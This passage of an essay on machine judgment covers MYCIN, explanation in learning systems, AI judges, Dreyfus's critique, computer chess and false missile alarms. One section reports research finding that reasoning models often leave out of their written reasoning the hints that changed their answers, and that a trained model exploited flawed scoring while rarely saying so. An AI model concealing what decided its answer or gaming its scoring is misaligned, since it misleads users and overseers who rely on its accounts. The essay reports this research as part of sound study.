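The ratings show that MYCIN prescribed at the level of the specialists rather than the students, but with only ten cases, its lead of two ratings over the best specialist does not show that it was the better prescriber. The assessors saw only the prescriptions, so their ratings are not evidence about MYCIN's explanations.

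### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, accepted in 1976 that computers could make legal and psychiatric decisions, and might even get some of them right. But he argued, in a passage that Moor quotes, that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared the computer to a person judging the affairs of a foreign culture. As an outsider to human life, it would decide on grounds that did not suit the situation. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he also foresaw in 1972 that the people affected by a computer's decision would find it difficult to contest.

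Moor replied that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. An outsider who learns enough can decide well. A visiting physician may know more about treating a community's illnesses than anyone who lives there, and a computer can be good at decisions about bacterial infections without ever having one. Moor also found the word "bases" unclear. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. A computer might one day support its legal decisions with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor claimed only that nothing rules this out in advance, not that it will happen.

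Moor's reply succeeds against the words "always and necessarily". MYCIN based its decisions on rules that specialists had supplied, and it is hard to see why a patient should refuse treatment just because a machine had applied them.

However, Moor's examples are medical, and in medicine the patient and the outsider want the same thing. A defendant facing prison, by contrast, can ask what entitles the court to punish him, and an accurate prediction of what judges usually do does not answer that question. Weizenbaum had already granted that the computer's decision might be correct, so defending its competence does not fully answer his objection. But he does not explain which bases for a decision are unacceptable and why, which later critics of AI judges have tried to do.

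### Explaining systems that learn

In MYCIN, the two things that Moor distinguished were almost the same, since the program justified a decision by citing the rule that produced it. In a system that learns from data, they can differ. A large neural network may contain billions of numbers that a training procedure has gradually adjusted, and printing them would not explain its decisions. Engineers have responded to this problem in several ways.

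One approach is to keep the model simple enough to read. The crude formulas that predict well in psychology are this simple, as is a credit score that adds a few points for each year in business. Anyone can follow the sum and check it. But a learned weight usually has less justification than one of MYCIN's rules. The specialist behind the tetracycline rule could have been asked about the drug's effect on teeth, whereas a weight fitted to old loans reflects only a pattern in those loans. The pattern may have a good explanation, or it may come from past prejudice.

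Another method keeps the complicated model unchanged and fits an explanation to it afterwards. Software changes the details of a case slightly, records how the output changes, and builds a simple formula that approximates the model for similar cases. The formula can be accurate for small changes and wrong for larger ones.

Suppose an unreadable lending program happens to score businesses by multiplying their years of trading by their monthly profit in thousands of pounds, and lends to those that score 12 or more. A baker with two years of trading and a profit of £3,000 a month scores 6. An explanation fitted near this case would report that another year adds 3 points and another £1,000 of monthly profit adds 2. The baker would conclude that achieving both would bring the score only to 11:

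fitted explanation: 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 (refuse)

lending program: 3 × 4 = 12 (lend)

The baker might give up on a plan that would have worked. Another kind of fitted explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a monthly profit of £6,000. That is true and more useful, but it does not explain why a lender should multiply these two numbers.

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help them solve problems because each new word depends on the words already written. The written reasoning also looks much more like a doctor's or a judge's explanation than a list of weights does. But it may not include everything that affected the answer.

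### Does written reasoning show what decided the answer?

Researchers can test this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a professor favoured option C, or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting.

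If the model gave another answer without the hint and switched to C with it, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned using the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned using it, so readers could not take length as a sign of completeness.

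In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks whose flawed scoring gave full marks for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These percentages are for models from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The experiment also tests for omissions. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it may still have relied on some of the steps it wrote down, and it may need them when a problem is too hard to solve in one go. But omissions matter a great deal to a refused borrower. If the borrower's postcode tipped the decision and the explanation discusses only income, the borrower would contest the wrong thing, even if every sentence in the explanation were true.

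MYCIN's record of its rules did not have this weakness. Language models can discuss almost any subject and could easily have told Clancey's students about tetracycline and teeth, so they are better than MYCIN at justifying a decision but worse at showing how they reached it.

### Can a prediction be a judgment?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that a machine would be unfit to replace a judge even if engineers solved this problem and the machine reported exactly how it had decided. This version of the objection does not depend on the machine making mistakes, being unconscious or being impossible to understand.

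The argument uses an imaginary creature called the syntax monster, which predicts future texts from statistical patterns in existing ones. It can produce a human judge's ruling word for word before the judge has written it. Suppose a court replaces the judge with the monster, and it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why and the monster reports the real basis for its ruling, it can say only that certain patterns of words tend to follow others. This may explain why the monster produced that ruling, but it gives no reason why Tom *should* pay.

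A human judge could give an equally useless answer. If the judge told Tom that he had lost because the court had not yet had lunch, Tom would be right to dismiss the answer as ridiculous. Ebrahimi Afrouzi requires only that the basis of a ruling be the sort of thing that could justify it. This standard is deliberately low. Even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, because citing a rule is an attempt at justification, even if a poor one.

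Many jobs don't have this requirement. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, since the economist also works from causes and correlations. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the argument extends beyond courts to any decision that has to be justified to the person it affects, such as whether to grant a loan.

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view. He thinks an AI judge should be assessed on whether it can write persuasive arguments for its rulings, even if it did not reach the rulings through those arguments. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that attaching a good argument to a decision made on an improper basis does not make the decision proper. In many hard cases, several outcomes are defensible and none is right before the court rules, so the ruling gets part of its authority from how the court reached it. A human judge could review each case afresh and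 supply a real basis, but that would make the machine's ruling redundant.

A related argument is that writing an opinion is part of how a judge decides. A judge is not allowed to reach an outcome that cannot be justified in legal terms, so the duty to give reasons shapes the decision from the start. On this view, a different process cannot add the opinion later. Publishing a program's code or training data is more like giving access to the court's files than writing an opinion, because the parties still have to work out the reasoning themselves.

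The argument also concerns cases in which the law leaves the judge a choice, so the judge must weigh the particular circumstances and take responsibility for the result. A system trained on past rulings tends to average away differences between judges as noise, although some of those differences come from discretion that the law intended. This complicates the case for consistency. The argument does not imply that people are better at everything judges do. It relies on what democracies currently take a judge to be, which they could change.

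Both arguments depend on the claim that an AI system only follows correlations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers this a permanent feature of systems that learn from data, which on this account just predict what people would decide or approve. That describes a program that guesses verdicts from the wording of case files, but it less clearly describes a language model that writes down a legal rule, applies it to the facts and reaches an answer that would have been different under a different rule. Statistics explain how the model came to do this, but the rule may still have determined its answer. Experiments like the one with the hints can investigate whether it did, and so far they give reason to doubt it.

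The argument is also weaker against older programs. MYCIN applied rules that specialists had written because they thought them medically right. It did not predict what a doctor would prescribe. A similar program for simple legal claims could cite the rule it applied. Such a program seems to meet Ebrahimi Afrouzi's low standard, even if a learned system were far more accurate.

### Are human reasons any better?

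People also explain their decisions without knowing what caused them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it. The result with the hints was similar, since the explanation there also left out something that had changed the answer.

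Clancey found something similar in medicine, where more is at stake than with stockings and people might be expected to know their own minds better. When the physicians who worked on MYCIN were asked to justify rules they believed and followed every day, they very often could not say why the rules were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not recalling conscious steps. Clancey did not think they were guessing. The steps behind a rule stay the same from patient to patient, so an expert need not go through them each time. A doctor can therefore have a good reason for a decision and be unable to state it.

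Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human judges have no real reasons either, this objection discredits human courts without making machines any more acceptable. It also doesn't matter that a judge's reasoning takes place in brain cells that have no understanding of law, because brain cells correspond to a computer's circuits. The fair comparison is between the judge's conscious reasoning and the machine's statistical procedure.

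The first answer is right, but it does not help anyone who has to choose whether a judge or a machine should decide a defendant's case. If both give reasons that may not be the real ones, that flaw is a weaker ground for rejecting the machine. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also admits to having no fully satisfactory answer about juries, which decide serious cases in secret and give no reasons. One possible reply is that juries settle only questions of fact, where correlations are a proper basis for a decision. If so, a machine could in principle do a juror's work.

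Machines have a practical advantage over human judges, who cannot forget a first hearing and decide the same case again with one fact changed. A bank can rerun a lending program as often as it likes. Suppose the program rejects the baker's application, and the reason given is that the bakery's largest customer was about to close. The bank can change the file to show that customer staying open, leave everything else alone and run the application again. If the result is still a refusal, the expected closure was not enough to explain it, and the bank should look for another reason before it writes to the baker.

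## What is the neo-intuitionist objection, and is the argument sound?

The neo-intuitionist objection is that computers can miss facts that matter because nobody expected them to matter and so nobody entered them. For example, a bank that reruns a loan application with one fact changed can test only the facts in the file. Most people would accept that some machines have this weakness, but several of the philosophers who developed the objection wanted to show that every computer must have it because of how computers work.

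"Neo-intuitionist" is an uncommon name for people who hold this view. Gill (2019), in *From judgment to calculation*, uses a more familiar word when crediting Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum with contributing to a "humanistic vision" of technology. In this debate, intuition means a trained ability to see what a situation requires without working it out step by step. A neo-intuitionist need not agree with intuitionists in mathematics or ethics. Intuitionists in mathematics think that mathematical objects are constructions of the mind, and they reject some standard methods of proof for that reason. Intuitionists in ethics think that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else.

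### Descartes and the machine with too few parts

The French philosopher René Descartes gave an early version of the argument in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He wrote that a machine might do some things better than people but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act from understanding. He called human reason a "universal instrument" because people can use it in all kinds of situations. He thought a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action, and that no machine could have enough parts to handle everything that happens in a human life.

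In the original French, Descartes called such a machine "morally impossible", by which he meant impossible for all practical purposes. He did not claim to have proved it impossible. Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, therefore reads the passage as a bet about what engineers could build, which later science might show to be wrong.

The machines Descartes knew were clocks and mechanical animals, in which each mechanism does one job. A computer can do a different job whenever someone loads a different program. Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes the passage from Descartes and points out that its argument is plausible only if a machine has fairly few possible states. A row of 300 on-off switches has 2^300 possible settings, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computers therefore have plenty of possible states, though this doesn't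 mean they will respond sensibly in each one.

Dreyfus replaced Descartes's argument, which had concluded that people must have an immaterial soul, with one he considered nearly its opposite. He suggested that people cope with new sorts of situations because they have bodies, which they use to move around and get things done. A computer without a body might fail in such situations however many states it had.

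### Turing's traffic lights

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed another version in his paper on whether machines can think, and called it the argument from informality of behaviour. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights come on together. The driver may decide that stopping is safest, and that decision may cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

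He did not agree that this shows people are not machines. As he reconstructed the argument, anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, but there is no such set of rules, so people cannot be machines. This is a fallacy, like concluding that a street must be dry because it has not rained, when a burst pipe could have made it wet.

Turing then tried to repair the argument by distinguishing rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at red lights. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a human body. Turing's example was that if you pinch a man, he will squeak. Every machine obeys a complete set of such laws, so if no such set covered everything people do, people would not be machines. But nobody has shown that no such set exists. People can discover these laws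 only by observation, and they can never be sure they have searched enough to rule out a complete set.

Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester to show how little a failed search for rules proves. Given any 16-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. An observer might have concluded that the machine followed no rules, even though it was running Turing's program.

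### Rules for applying rules

Dreyfus thought that Turing had considered only rules about what people should do, and that the harder question was whether rules could describe what people actually do. This is unfair to Turing, whose laws of behaviour did describe what people actually do. But Dreyfus also made an argument in *What Computers Can't Do* that Turing had not answered. He took it from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

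To apply the rule to stop at a red light, a driver has to recognise that the light ahead is a traffic signal rather than a shop sign, that it controls this lane, and that no police officer is waving cars through. A second rule could specify when the first one applies, but the driver would have to apply that rule too, which would require a third. If every rule needed another rule for its application, the driver could never act on the first one.

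People do drive, so the regress must stop somewhere. Dreyfus accepted that computer scientists could say it stops for machines too. They disagreed with Wittgenstein about where, since he thought that for people it stops wherever the situation makes the meaning of the rule evident. A computer is not in a situation in this sense, so its makers must start from data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card, and assume that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour can be built up from such data.

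Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and told readers who doubted this to multiply by ten. Dreyfus replied that no list of facts would capture even what a chair is. People recognise chairs as things to sit on because of the shape of their bodies, because they get tired, and because they have a custom of using furniture. None of these can be understood in isolation either. He admitted that this regress alone did not refute artificial intelligence. To refute it, he would also have to show that the world cannot be analysed into determinate data.

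Researchers who built robots ran into a practical version of this difficulty, known as the frame problem. Wheeler explains it with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch its power source from a room. The power source is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but a bomb is on the wagon too, and it blows up the robot. Its makers build a second robot that checks every side effect of its plans before acting. This one never moves, because there are too many side effects to check. Nearly all of them are irrelevant, such as the change in the number of objects in the room.

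The obvious solution, giving the robot rules of thumb about which facts are relevant, leads back to Wittgenstein's regress, because the robot would need more rules to work out which of those rules were relevant at the moment. By this time, engineers had built machines that could get stuck in the regress.

### From novice to expert

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later based an account of human learning on the same idea. They described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor specified. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine, which no instructor can describe exactly. Competent drivers have more cues than they can attend to, so they choose a goal, such as reaching the airport quickly, and concentrate on whatever affects it. A proficient driver coming into a wet bend sees immediately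 that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake. An expert lifts off the accelerator immediately, without deliberating.

On this account, people need rules mainly when they are beginners, and a program that only follows rules will never get far beyond that stage. The brothers may be right about how people become experts, but MYCIN is evidence against their conclusion about programs. It worked entirely from rules, yet outside specialists rated its prescriptions as highly as those of Stanford's own specialists. A program can evidently match an expert's results in a narrow field without going through the stages people go through to become experts.

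Rousse and Scapini point out that text-writing programs let novices produce work that used to require a long apprenticeship. They think that expertise is becoming the ability to direct machines more capable than oneself, and that people should keep supplying the judgment and taking responsibility for the results.

### The argument in five steps

These writers differ on many points, but the following argument brings together most of what they say:

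1. Situations are open-ended, so nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter to a decision.
2. Any set of rules is finite.
3. Applying a rule well takes a judgment about whether it is relevant to the situation.
4. Rules cannot fully supply that judgment.
5. People have this judgment and machines do not.

Therefore, machines will fail in some unexpected situations that a skilled person would handle well.

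Turing accepted that situations are open-ended, and this is hard to deny for most of life. Dreyfus gave the example of betting on horses in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). A bettor may look at each horse's form, but the result could also depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or whether a jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a machine could not examine infinitely many possible factors, and that if it ignored some, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

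Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replied with a long and often scornful memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He pointed out that any human bettor will also sometimes do worse than some other bettor. Few people at the racetrack know about the goldenrod. Dreyfus had compared real computers with an imaginary person who never overlooks anything, a mistake Papert called the "superhuman human fallacy". Open-ended situations are therefore a problem for people as well as machines, and the objection has to explain why people cope with them better.

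It is also true that any set of rules is finite, but a single rule can cover infinitely many cases. The method of addition taught in school fits on one page, and it works for numbers that nobody has ever written down. Similarly, a hospital monitor can have a rule to sound an alarm for any reading outside the normal range, without a list of every abnormal reading. A machine with finitely many rules can therefore still respond to an unexpected case, though its response may be wrong, since a patient may be in danger while every reading is normal.

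Whether applying a rule takes judgment depends on what "applying" means. A thermostat turns on the heating when the air around it is cold, without considering whether its rule is relevant. Machines can execute a rule without interpreting it, so they can avoid the regress. But if someone has left a window open beside the thermostat, it will overheat the rest of the house. To get good results, something has to take account of the open window. *Sensibility in applied ethics* likewise argues that no set of moral rules contains the sensibility people need to correct how those rules are misapplied.

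An animal or machine can sometimes respond only to what is relevant without separately judging what is relevant. Wheeler describes a robot that Barbara Webb built to imitate a female cricket looking for a mate. Its circuits respond to the rhythm of the male's song, and other sounds don't produce the right movement, so the robot never has to search through sounds to decide which one matters. Wheeler concedes that this falls short of human flexibility. A machine with many such mechanisms would avoid the frame problem, but Descartes would still object that no machine could have enough of them. Giving the machine one general method of reasoning instead would answer Descartes but bring back the frame problem.

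### Two meanings of "rule"

The argument depends mostly on the claim that rules cannot fully supply judgment, which has two possible meanings. One is that nobody can write down instructions that would give another person good judgment. This is plausible, and the nurses who recognised infections in babies before they could say how are a good example. But it does not show that a computer cannot have good judgment, because a computer need not work from such instructions. Samuel, for example, never told his checkers program how much weight to give each feature of the board.

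The claim may instead mean that the processes in a person's brain follow no laws that a computer could carry out. That would rule out judgment in computers, but the examples of nurses and drivers do not support it. Moor made this reply to Dreyfus in 1979. He agreed that people usually grasp a whole situation at once and pick out what is essential, without being aware of any analysis. But what looks lawless at one level may be lawlike at another, so the unconscious activity could still consist of steps that a computer can perform. Papert had made a similar point by noting that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina.

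Dreyfus accepted that the brain produces intelligent behaviour, so he could not easily claim that judgment is beyond any physical mechanism. He limited his conclusion to digital computers, and wrote that further significant progress in some areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine, of which the brain was the only known example. To defend this, he needed a reason why a digital computer could not reproduce what the brain does. The fact that people are not aware of following rules does not provide one. Moor's reply shows that Dreyfus had not ruled out the possibility, but it does not show that computers can reproduce what the brain does.

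The argument is persuasive if a reader accepts the claim about rules in its plausible sense and then draws the conclusion that only the other sense supports. It is therefore unsound as a proof that computers must fail. The remaining claim, that people have this kind of judgment and machines do not, is an empirical one about particular people and machines.

Parts of that claim have become false since neo-intuitionists made it. Moor's example of something computers couldn't do was understand a pun. He noted that readers see at once the several meanings of "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had", while the computers of 1979 were hopeless at this. Language models now routinely explain such puns. Dreyfus wrote that nobody knew how to begin making a versatile dictation machine and that further progress was unlikely, because listeners hear the same sound waves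 as different speech sounds depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. He was right about how much context matters, but phones now take dictation using programs that learned from recordings which words tend to occur together, without having a body or being given a theory of context.

Ladd's 1989 version of the objection avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on a claim about what computers can never do. He thought people were better than computers wherever a task required "judgment". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded from this that people must keep the ability to step in and take back control where a computer error could be disastrous, even if the task requires no judgment. Someone who expects computers to improve can accept this advice. Its value depends on how often computers go wrong and how well people do when they take over, and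 we can't learn either from an argument about rules.

### Can anyone program a grandmaster's intuition?

Both sides made claims about chess that could be tested. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus mocked this prediction in 1965. By then, a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert soon arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

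Papert was more interested in why Dreyfus thought that checkers suited computers and chess did not. Chess offers more legal moves, about 30 in a typical position compared with 7 in checkers. For a program that looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, this makes a large difference:

chess: 30^6 = 729,000,000 sequences

checkers: 7^6 = 117,649 sequences

A machine that examined a million sequences a second would need 12 minutes for the chess position and about a tenth of a second for the checkers position. A machine a thousand times faster would need less than a second for the chess position. So the difference between the games is one of quantity, and faster machines could overcome it. Papert complained that in Dreyfus's theory of computing there was "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

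The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot knew far more about chess, having studied how masters think. In *Computers and Intuition*, van den Herik recalls approaching De Groot in 1978 with a plan for a doctoral project on computer chess and predicting that the research would eventually lead to a program stronger than the world champion. De Groot agreed to supervise the project but told him the prediction was wrong. He argued that intuition is a vital part of chess, that grandmasters play so well because they have it, and that it cannot be programmed, so computers will never play at grandmaster level.

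At van den Herik's doctoral examination in 1983, the university extended the proceedings by ten minutes so that De Groot could dispute the point in public. The two men debated it again in 1987 before an audience in Leiden. The organiser announced an even split in the audience at the start and another after an hour of discussion, although many people had changed sides.

On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Computers then pulled far ahead. Van den Herik estimates that Jonny, the program that won the computer championship in 2015, was about 400 points stronger than the human champion, Magnus Carlsen, on the Elo scale that chess players use for ratings. The scale converts a lead of D points into an expected share of the points in a match:

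expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a 400-point lead, the share is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%. In an 11-game match, Carlsen could expect to score about one point.

De Groot's conclusion was false, so at least one step in his reasoning was wrong. Van den Herik sees two ways to revise the argument. The first is to drop the claim that intuition is vital to chess, because a program without intuition beat the world champion. The second is to drop the claim that intuition cannot be programmed. On the second view, intuition is a form of knowledge that people have not interpreted correctly, and it was already implicit in the chess knowledge that Deep Blue's programmers put into the machine.

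The first revision fits Deep Blue better. Grandmasters look at few moves and need intuition to choose them, while Deep Blue examined millions of positions a second. Intuition may therefore be vital to the way people play chess but unnecessary for playing it well. De Groot could have been right that grandmasters depend on intuition, and even that nobody can program it, but wrong about how well computers would play. He had not considered that a machine might play equally well by a different method.

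Choosing between the revisions also depends on what intuition is. De Groot defined it as making judgments or decisions in a way that cannot be made explicit. He thought a program could not have it because chess players cannot explain it. The British computer scientist Donald Michie, whom van den Herik interviewed in 1981, defined intuition as rule-based behaviour in which the rules are "not accessible for consciousness". If Michie was right, a programmer who found the rules could put them in a program, even though the player could not state them.

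Van den Herik started from Michie's definition and considers it undeniable that mental intuition is programmable. But the definition alone cannot establish that, because it assumes that there are rules to find, which Dreyfus disputed. De Groot's definition has a similar weakness. It covers only what people can make explicit, and a program may acquire an ability that nobody has made explicit, as Samuel's did when it adjusted its own weights. Simon's definition, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", is easier to test. Falchi quotes it and adds that most of the recent progress in artificial intelligence has been on recognition tasks.

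The chess results count against any claim that a machine can handle only positions its makers foresaw. Most serious games soon reach a position that has never occurred before, and programs play these positions better than any person. But the board, the kinds of pieces and the object of the game never change. If Carlsen collapsed during a game, a spectator would see that winning no longer mattered. A chess program would go on waiting for his move, because its input includes nothing about his health. The neo-intuitionist objection concerns open-ended situations, and chess is not open-ended.

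### From "not programmed for" to "not trained for"

Turing had suggested that researchers could get around the problem of writing enough rules by programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. The Dreyfus brothers took this possibility more seriously than might be expected. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they traced two opposed visions of the computer back to the early 1950s and were far more sympathetic to the one modelled on the brain. The modeller gives a neural network a history of examples, and the network adjusts its own parameters until it produces the right outputs. Dreyfus and Dreyfus stress that nobody has to supply rules derived from a theory of the subject.

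This removes much of the original objection. Dreyfus argued that programmers could never state everything that matters to a decision, but with a learning system they don't have to, which is why the dictation program succeeded.

However, a learning system's history is also finite. Suppose a bank trains a program on its old loans. By coincidence, every applicant in the records who had traded for more than five years also owned their shop, and nobody else did. These owners repaid their loans, and most of the others did not. The program could learn to lend to people who have traded for more than five years, or it could learn to lend to people who own their shop. Both rules give the same answer for every loan in the records, so checking the program against those records cannot reveal which rule it has learned.

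Then a baker who has traded for ten years in rented premises applies for a loan. One rule approves it and the other refuses it. The old loan records can't show which rule is right, because they include no such applicant. A loan officer who had seen only those records couldn't tell either, but loan officers also know that a lender can claim a shop if the borrower stops paying, and that ten years of trading suggests the baker can run a business.

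A program's makers can train it on more than old loans. The millions of documents used to train a language model include many explanations of why lenders care about property, so the model may assess the baker's case as sensibly as the officer does. Broad training therefore leaves fewer situations that are new to the system. Some will remain, because the world keeps changing after training ends and some differences that matter will not have appeared in any document.

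Learning therefore answers only part of the objection. A machine that learns can handle some situations it was not programmed for, but it may still fail in situations it was not trained for, and these can be harder to identify. A doctor could read MYCIN's rules, find the one about giving tetracycline to children under eight, and look for gaps in the list. Nobody can read through a neural network in that way. The network will usually produce an answer for the baker whether or not it has learned anything that applies to rented premises, so a refusal based on a real pattern can look the same as one based on a coincidence.

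The new complaint also applies to people, since they too have learned from a finite past. A neo-intuitionist can no longer base the objection on the difference between following rules and seeing what matters, because a neural network does not follow rules that anyone wrote. The objection has to be that people extend what they have learned to new cases better than machines do. Researchers can measure whether this is true, and the answer may change with each generation of machines.

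### Habit and surprise

One recent version of the objection is about what happens after something unexpected occurs. In his 1950 paper, Turing considered the complaint that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had done some calculation in a hurry and got it wrong. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, thinks he dismissed the complaint too quickly, because his reply covers only trivial surprises. A surprise is trivial if someone merely failed to predict an event, and non-trivial if it makes people reconsider how they understand the world or their own place in it.

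Even trivial surprise can be a problem for systems that learn. Delacroix draws on research showing that some of them gradually lose the ability to be surprised. They become more certain with every observation, however odd the observation is, until new evidence hardly affects them. A simple average behaves in the same way. Suppose a hospital forecasts its daily arrivals by averaging all past days, and that it has seen 50 patients a day over 1,000 days. An epidemic begins and the number jumps to 100. After ten days of this, the forecast is:

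(1,000 × 50 + 10 × 100) ÷ 1,010 ≈ 50.5

The hospital is still preparing for half the patients it will get. If its forecast instead moved a fifth of the way towards each day's figure, it would reach 60 after one day and about 95 after ten. But an ordinary busy day would also move the forecast, even though nothing had changed. Engineers have to balance reacting too slowly against reacting too much. The research that Delacroix describes does this by keeping a system slightly uncertain, even after a long period without change.

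Delacroix does not think that such methods give a machine non-trivial surprises, because such surprises depend on habit. A habit is a pattern of behaviour or thought that has become so familiar that it takes effort to become aware of it again. Habits can stop people from noticing what is new, but Delacroix argues that without them people would have no settled sense of how things are or should be for a new experience to upset. Breaking a habit, such as smoking, can be painful because the body is involved too. A computer may store the results of calculations it often repeats and may later have to discard them, but discarding them takes only some extra processing.

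A machine probably doesn't need any of this to make good decisions in an epidemic. The hospital wants a forecast that adjusts quickly, which doesn't require a painful change of habit. But Delacroix is mainly concerned with moral decisions, where the unexpected may show that people have been pursuing the wrong aim. Suppose the hospital bans visitors to limit infection, and a nurse sees a man die alone while his wife waits in the car park. The nurse may conclude that the ban is wrong even though it has limited infection, whereas a program that measures only infections would record it as a success.

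Someone could tell the program to count such deaths as a harm, or a language model trained on accounts of similar cases might raise the issue. Delacroix's argument does not rule out either possibility. Nor does it show that staff will respond as the nurse did, since Delacroix accepts that fear, habit or ideological certainty can take away people's capacity for surprise. Another nurse who had enforced the ban for a year might walk past the same car without looking in.

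## What do machines do in situations nobody planned for?

To learn how machines behave in unexpected situations, people have to study real cases, because arguments about rules can't settle the question. Failures are the easiest cases to find because investigators and journalists write them up. A few are documented well enough to show what assumptions the system relied on, what happened instead and who noticed.

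### The moon over Greenland

In 1960, the United States had a radar at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles coming over the horizon. Missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive, leaving the president perhaps 10 minutes to decide whether to fire back. The system's designers assumed that a large object appearing in that part of the sky would be an attack.

On 5 October, the moon rose in the area the radar was monitoring. The system's designers had not considered the moon, so when it reflected the radar's signals, NORAD, the American command centre, received a warning of a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar had correctly detected something big coming over the horizon.

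The people in charge at NORAD recognised that the alarm was false, but some accounts describe a routine check and others a "sense of panic". According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar had reported dozens of missiles, and NORAD went to its maximum alert level. Scientists found a reliable fix within a few weeks. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, dates the first false warnings to these "echoes from the moon".

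It may seem strange that a system could be 99.9% certain of an attack when the true chance was close to zero. But a program can only divide its confidence among the explanations it contains. Imagine a simple program, not the one at Thule, that considers two explanations for an echo, an attack and an electrical fault. If an attack is 999 times as likely as a fault, then:

confidence in an attack = 999 ÷ (999 + 1) = 99.9%

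Now add the moon to the list. It rises far more often than anyone launches missiles, so suppose it is a thousand times as likely as an attack:

confidence in an attack = 999 ÷ (999 + 1 + 999,000) ≈ 0.1%

Leaving out the moon does not make the program any less certain. It makes the program certain of something else.

### Sunlight on the clouds

The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm in 1983. At Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow, a computer searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes how Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, began a shift there on the evening of 26 September. After a few quiet hours, the system reported that five American missiles were on their way.

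The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds. Unlike the designers at Thule, the Soviet engineers had foreseen this problem. They had a program to filter out such reflections, but it failed, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. So a machine can go wrong even in a situation its designers planned for, if their precaution doesn't work.

Petrov judged the alarm to be false and reported it as a false alarm. He later attributed this to "a funny feeling in my gut", but Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* lists three reasons for his doubt. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. A program could have compared the number of missiles with a plausible attack, or waited for the radar to agree, but only if someone had thought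 to include those checks.

He could easily have passed the warning on. According to an account held by the National Security Archive, he was certain that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". His superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

An American radar made a third mistake of this kind on 3 October 1979. According to the National Security Archive, the station at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference to decide what it was. In all three cases, the equipment detected something real but misclassified it.

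### Thousands of dark traffic lights

The driverless-car company Waymo planned for broken traffic lights. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If a car's software can't determine whether to go, the car can first request confirmation from the company.

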